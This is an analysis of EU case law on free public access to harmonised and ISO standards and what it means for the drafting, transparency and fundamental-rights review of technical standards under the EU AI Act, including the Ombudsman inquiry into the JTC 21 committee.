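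The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 21 April 2026 in *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026). It formally ruled that individuals who have had access to the official and authentic version of the ISO standards cannot use the lack of publication to insist on a different method. It also ruled that the standards "must be freely accessible" under a system that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must bear the cost of creating this access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standards.

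The foundation thus won the right to read the standards but could not require a different test. In 2022 the Court had held that the standards could bind the public only if they were published, whereas in 2026 it was enough that the foundation had seen the official text. The formal ruling does not cover someone who never had access. By the reasoning of both judgments, the ISO method would probably not bind such a person, but the Court will have to confirm that in another case.

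Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, suggested that the judgment might force ISO to open many of its standards to the public, but the Court placed the duty and the cost on the EU. Génération Sans Tabac (2026), in *Cigarette emissions*, stressed that campaigners can no longer rely on rival methods, even scientific ones, and must ask the EU institutions to change the official one. That is a fair account of the outcome for cigarettes, but it would not fully apply to harmonised standards, because the presumption of conformity leaves room to argue that a standard is deficient.

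CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment, saying it confirmed "the current approach" to access and clarified the position of harmonised standards. They are right that the Court again did not address whether copyright exists. But the case was about ISO methods named in a directive, and the Court did not approve any existing access arrangement in its formal ruling or its press release.

IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* gives a fuller account of the two bodies' position. They hold that the EU has no immediate duty to publish the standards or organise access through its own institutions, because people can request documents under Regulation 1049/2001 and the national bodies adopt the international texts anyway. The ruling supports them on publication, but it is much less clear that case-by-case requests amount to a "general" and "effective" system.

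### Access in practice

A decision described by the European Commission (2025) illustrates the problem. The responsible department missed the deadline for answering an applicant's request for a list of standards, and the applicant complained on 29 July 2024. The department replied on 13 November with a link to a Commission web page where the applicant could obtain the documents after signing in with an EU Login account. For one of them, EN ISO 14020:2001 on environmental labels, the Commission had only the cover and foreword in English.

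The 2024 ruling doesn't give access to standards that the Commission never received, because Regulation 1049/2001 covers only documents that an institution holds. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) writes in *Common Specifications* that copyright restrictions have kept some standards from reaching the Commission.

According to IBF Solutions, the national standards bodies have set up their own platforms since the ruling. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say they aim to combine "free readability" with respect for copyright. The Commission has gone further in public. Its head of standards policy, Guillaume Roty, told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that the case law requires standards to be "public, free, and accessible" (EESC, 2026).

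On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. It would write the Court's rulings into legislation and create repositories where businesses, authorities and citizens could consult the standards for free, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A repository would fit the Court's wording better than individual requests do. But the European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and the present arrangements apply until they adopt it.

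### The action by ISO and IEC

On 6 December 2024, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), asked the General Court to stop the European Commission from releasing their international standards (Case T-631/24). The action challenges the European Commission's decision of 27 September 2024 to grant access to those standards, according to the French notice in the Official Journal, *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025).

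The English notice, *Case T-631/24* (2025), lists ISO and IEC's grounds. They complain that the Commission did not consult them, as Article 4(4) of Regulation 1049/2001 requires when it is unclear whether an outside party's document should be released. They also argue that the Commission never examined whether an overriding public interest justified disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, or whether disclosure would damage the EU's international relations.

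The 2026 cigarette judgment weakens the argument about public interest, because the Court required free access to ISO standards that were not harmonised. It does not fully answer the argument, because the tobacco directive names those standards and makes them compulsory. The argument about international relations may be harder for the Commission to rebut. The international relations exception is in Article 4(1) of the Regulation, which has no public-interest override, so the reasoning that succeeded in the 2024 case would not be enough. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

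### Who would pay

The standards bodies object that making standards free to read will cut off the income that funds the system. Kommerskollegium takes this objection seriously and warns in *Uncertainty in Standardisation* that the 2024 ruling puts the current way of developing standards at risk, and with it the EU's ability to support safe products across its market.

There are good replies to the objection for European standards. The case law covers only standards with legal effects in the EU, and CEN and CENELEC publish many others that their members can keep selling. Free reading on a screen also need not replace every sale, since a company that designs products from a standard may pay for a copy it can search, share and annotate. Regulation 1025/2012 already allows EU grants for standards work, and the Court's 2026 remark about costs suggests using public funds to pay for access. This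 would move part of the expense from the firms that use standards to taxpayers. That is reasonable in return for being able to read the law, but the amount would still have to be agreed.

International standards are a harder problem because ISO and IEC sell them worldwide, and a free official copy in the EU could cost them sales elsewhere. Unlike CEN's members, they can also withhold their texts from EU legislation altogether. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a commentary for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) links the dispute over access directly to the use of international standards in EU rules.

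The Commission also cannot easily avoid this problem by adopting common specifications, which are technical requirements it may set itself when suitable harmonised standards are lacking. Kommerskollegium expects these specifications either to omit international standards, and so diverge from practice in the rest of the world, or to copy them without compensation and lead to litigation.

### International texts in the AI standards

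This dispute could affect the AI Act's standards because many of them draw on texts by ISO and IEC. The European Ombudsman describes JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, as in charge of developing harmonised standards for the Act. JTC 21 has already adopted ISO/IEC documents on AI terminology and risk management as European standards.

If the Commission cites an AI standard in the Official Journal, the 2024 ruling gives the public a strong claim to read it. A loan applicant rejected by an AI system might want to know what bias tests the standard required. But the standard may refer to a separate ISO/IEC document for a definition or a test method, just as the gravel standard in *James Elliott* relied on another text for its sulphur test. The Court has not decided whether free access extends to such a document when the Commission has not cited it and no EU law names it. Without access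 to that document, the applicant might learn that the developer had to test for bias but not how the developer had to do it.

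## What does the ruling mean for standards under the EU AI Act?

Under *James Elliott*, a standard for the AI Act becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. As of February 2026 the Commission had not cited any, and there is no sign that it has since. The dispute has therefore centred on the drafting stage, and on whether the ruling creates any duties before citation.

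### Articles 40 and 41

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its main product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications or assesses creditworthiness. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet requirements including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Many of these requirements are loosely worded. Article 10, for example, requires "sufficiently representative" training data and "appropriate" measures against bias.

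Article 40 applies the New Approach to these requirements, so a system built to a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet those the standard covers. It also requires participants in standardisation to ensure a balanced representation of interests. Complaints about who sits on the drafting committee therefore have a basis in the Act and do not depend entirely on *James Elliott*.

Article 41 provides a fallback if the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deliver standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission may then adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity, provided that no cited standard covers the requirements and none is expected within a reasonable time. If the Commission later cites a suitable standard, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

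### Two requests and a long delay

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, with the standards due in April 2025. In 2025 it replaced this request with one that matched the final text of the Act. In the revised request, it noted that the two bodies had accepted the first one and were already working on the standards.

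CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, missed the original date. Their Technical Board, which oversees the whole standards programme, adopted two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Under the more far-reaching measures, adopted in October, a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them, and a draft that won approval at the public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows. This saves months, but fewer people take part in the drafting, and the national members lose their last chance to reject a text. CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

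The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act that delay them, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

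### A CV-screening system before and after citation

Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs and builds it to a JTC 21 standard on data governance. The standard requires the company to check how well its training data represents different groups of applicants and to test the rankings separately for men and women.

Before the standard is cited, the company may follow it, but doing so has no special legal effect. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company must show the authorities that it meets Article 10, not just the standard, and they may find its tests inadequate. A national court could ask the Court of Justice what Article 10 means, but probably not what the uncited standard means.

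Once the standard is cited, the authorities must presume that the software meets the parts of Article 10 that the standard covers. To object, they would have to show that the company departed from the standard or that the standard falls short of the Act. Providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance, so no outside body needs to approve the tests before the product goes on sale.

A rejected applicant could complain to the market surveillance authority or, under Article 86, ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. The applicant could also sue the employer for discrimination. *James Elliott* would allow the national court hearing that claim to ask the Court of Justice how to read the standard, for instance whether testing by sex is enough when the software mainly marks down older women. The applicant could also cite the ruling to argue that the presumption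 of conformity does not decide the claim, just as it did not decide whether the stone in Ballymun was merchantable.

The second argument is only an analogy, because the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as remove obstacles to trade. An employer could therefore argue that the presumption should count for more here. But according to its preamble, the Act leaves existing law on employment and fundamental rights intact, so a court should still apply the ordinary test for discrimination. The employer could offer compliance with the standard as evidence, and some judges would probably find it persuasive.

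### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, has made the most developed attempt to apply *James Elliott* to the drafting of standards. In December 2024 it asked the Commission whether a process with no public minutes or list of participants allowed democratic control. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle for the standards bodies. It added that it was not responsible for what they produce or how they produce it.

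CEO then commissioned a legal paper and in July 2025 complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. According to the European Commission's later summary of the complaint, CEO argued from *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law and must respect the rule of law. It argued from the 2024 judgment on access that the rule of law includes openness and transparency. CEO concluded that, because the Commission plays a central role in the system, it must make sure that the process meets these principles. CEO wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

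The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) on 26 September 2025 and asked the Commission thirteen questions. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. She found the Commission's denial of responsibility "difficult to reconcile with recent case law" and quoted the phrase "detailed monitoring" from paragraph 45 of *James Elliott*.

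In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for checking the final drafts. It could have answered that paragraph 45 described the terms of one mandate for construction products, but it did not. It said that its earlier answer had been quoted incompletely, because that answer had also mentioned the Commission's power to endorse or refuse standards.

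According to the reply, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months as part of this monitoring, including on how they involve small firms and civil society. Seven officials from the Commission's digital department are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not vote or draft standards.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also plans to use its own staff for the final review, rather than the external consultants it has used for other standards.

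### Access to drafts and minutes

The Commission conceded much less on transparency. It argued that a standard has no legal effects before citation and so is not yet part of EU law, which means the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, let alone minutes or experts' contributions. It also argued that releasing such material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

This reading of the Court's decisions is sound, because both judgments relied on the effects of citation. But the public may still have a strong interest in reading drafts. A draft statute has no legal effect either, and in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018) the General Court annulled a refusal to release compromise texts from negotiations on EU legislation. That case depended on the special openness the EU owes its citizens when it legislates, so CEO would have to persuade a court that drafting a future harmonised standard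 is similar enough to legislating.

The argument about commercial harm is also stronger for some documents than for others. A leaked near-final draft could reduce sales of standards by CEN's members. Making an agenda or a list of employers public seems less likely to do so.

The right of access also covers only documents that an institution holds. In May 2025 CEO asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed affiliations. CEO did not ask it to reconsider. Yet a few officials can log in to the committee's online folders, and the standards bodies must send the Commission any draft it requests. The Commission would also find it hard to say that it does not hold its own comments from the February 2025 review.

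CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for without those people's consent. Even on the internal platform, an expert's entry shows only the national body that appointed them. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Anyone may also comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices, and outsiders cannot see who argued for them.

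Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April 2026. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she said the reply had clarified how the Commission supervised the work. She pointed out that the Court had not said whether an overriding public interest might also require the release of minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

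The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's part in the process, and the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

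The Ombudsman thus rejected CEO's claim that the Commission had acted improperly, but gave some support to CEO's main demand. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions. Her finding on substantive review also seems to rest largely on the Commission's plans and the 2025 review of drafts, since the Commission had apparently not yet cited any AI standard.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEO and the Commission disagree about who dominates the committee. No membership list is public, so CEO compiled its own. In a January 2025 report, it counted 143 members and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission says that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. It relies on a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on the closed platform, and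 the Commission admits that it has no official statistics.

Both counts could be right, because a self-employed consultant could appear as an independent in the questionnaire and as a consultant in CEO's figures. Reclassifying a small group would reverse the majority. The questionnaire's results also depend on who chose to answer and how they described themselves. A published list of affiliations would resolve most of this uncertainty, which is a good argument for CEO's most modest demand.

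Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may send someone to only a few. Still, civil society has more than a token presence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and the trade union confederation €366,000, for standardisation work of all kinds.

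The Commission rejects the expert-group model because it requires members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that requirement would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the requirement, but publishing members' affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission says only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

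### Fundamental rights

Even a committee that balanced all interests perfectly might be the wrong body to decide how much unfairness the law should tolerate. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that much of its real rule-making would happen in standardisation. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), question whether a method designed for product safety suits fundamental rights, which courts usually weigh case by case.

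Suppose the CV software shortlists 20% of the men who apply and 16% of the women, so that the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. The product passes if the standard requires a ratio of at least 0.8, but fails if the minimum is 0.9. Engineers can measure the ratio, but they can't work out from their technical expertise which limit is fair. They could compare only qualified applicants instead, but then someone would have to define "qualified". EU discrimination law sets no general numerical limit that the committee could copy.

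The Commission's best reply is that it reviews the resulting standards, and some evidence suggests that it takes this seriously. It examined the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. One reason was that ISO generally defines risk by its effect on objectives, such as those of an organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people.

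But the Commission also says that it may not interfere with technical content that complies with the law, and a limit of 0.8 could easily pass as technical content. The problem is harder because, under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests, which favours fixed numbers. The standard should also avoid interpreting the law, yet setting any fixed limit on bias means interpreting "appropriate" measures in Article 10.

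Supporters of the system also appeal to consensus and expertise. The Commission stresses that turning legal requirements into specifications takes specialised industry knowledge, and that companies will be the main users. These reasons justify giving engineers a large role in designing the tests, but not the authority to decide how much disadvantage job applicants must accept. Agreement within a committee doesn't give them that authority either when most of the people affected have no seat on it.

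The fact that harmonised standards are voluntary only partly answers concerns about their legitimacy. A large provider can afford to prove compliance in another way, but a small one may have little real choice. For some biometric systems, the Act adds a stronger incentive to use the standards, because a provider that does not fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications must have an outside body assess the system. Nor does voluntary use help an applicant whom the software rejects, since the provider decides whether to follow the standard.

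The objection is therefore convincing against standards that fix an acceptable level of unequal treatment, but much weaker against standards that specify how to measure bias, which groups to compare and what to record. A sensible division would leave those methods to JTC 21 and any limits on unequal treatment to a public authority.

### Common specifications and reform

Common specifications are the obvious tool for such limits. The Commission would adopt them as its own act, so there would be no doubt that a court could review them. Article 41 lists standards' insufficient attention to fundamental rights as a ground for adopting them. But it treats them as a substitute for missing standards, so permanently dividing the work between common specifications and standards would probably require a change in the law.

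In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications under Article 41, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay. Guidance would help companies prepare, but it would not give them the presumption of conformity.

Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, has raised concerns about a separate proposal to extend common specifications to sixteen other EU product laws. It thought the proposal was vague about when the Commission could use them and did not specify whether it must consider harmonised standards first. It also found it unclear whether preparing them would involve safeguards comparable to the consultation before a standardisation request. Article 41 of the AI Act is stricter about when common specifications can be used, because the Commission must first have requested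 harmonised standards. Consultation matters more here, since specifications written by officials in private would be no improvement on standards written by a closed committee. Kommerskollegium also reports that no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts had been offered for citation since March 2024, which could make common specifications a more tempting fallback for AI.

The Commission proposed a broader remedy in October 2026, a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the revision. EUbusiness reports that, besides providing free access to finished standards, the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities participate effectively. It also contains new transparency and accountability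 requirements. These could give the Commission the legal means that the Ombudsman asked about if they cover minutes and affiliations.

Other parts of the proposal aim to speed up standard-setting. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, partly by letting other organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work and by allowing interim documents to support conformity. An Expert Centre on European Standardisation would provide strategic direction, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Faster work may make participation harder, because small organisations find it hardest to comment at short notice. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued in December by SBS and two other business groups, welcomed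 the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

If JTC 21 roughly keeps to its timetable, it will finish the first AI standards under the present rules. Any greater openness in the meantime will depend on what the Commission can persuade CEN and CENELEC to accept.
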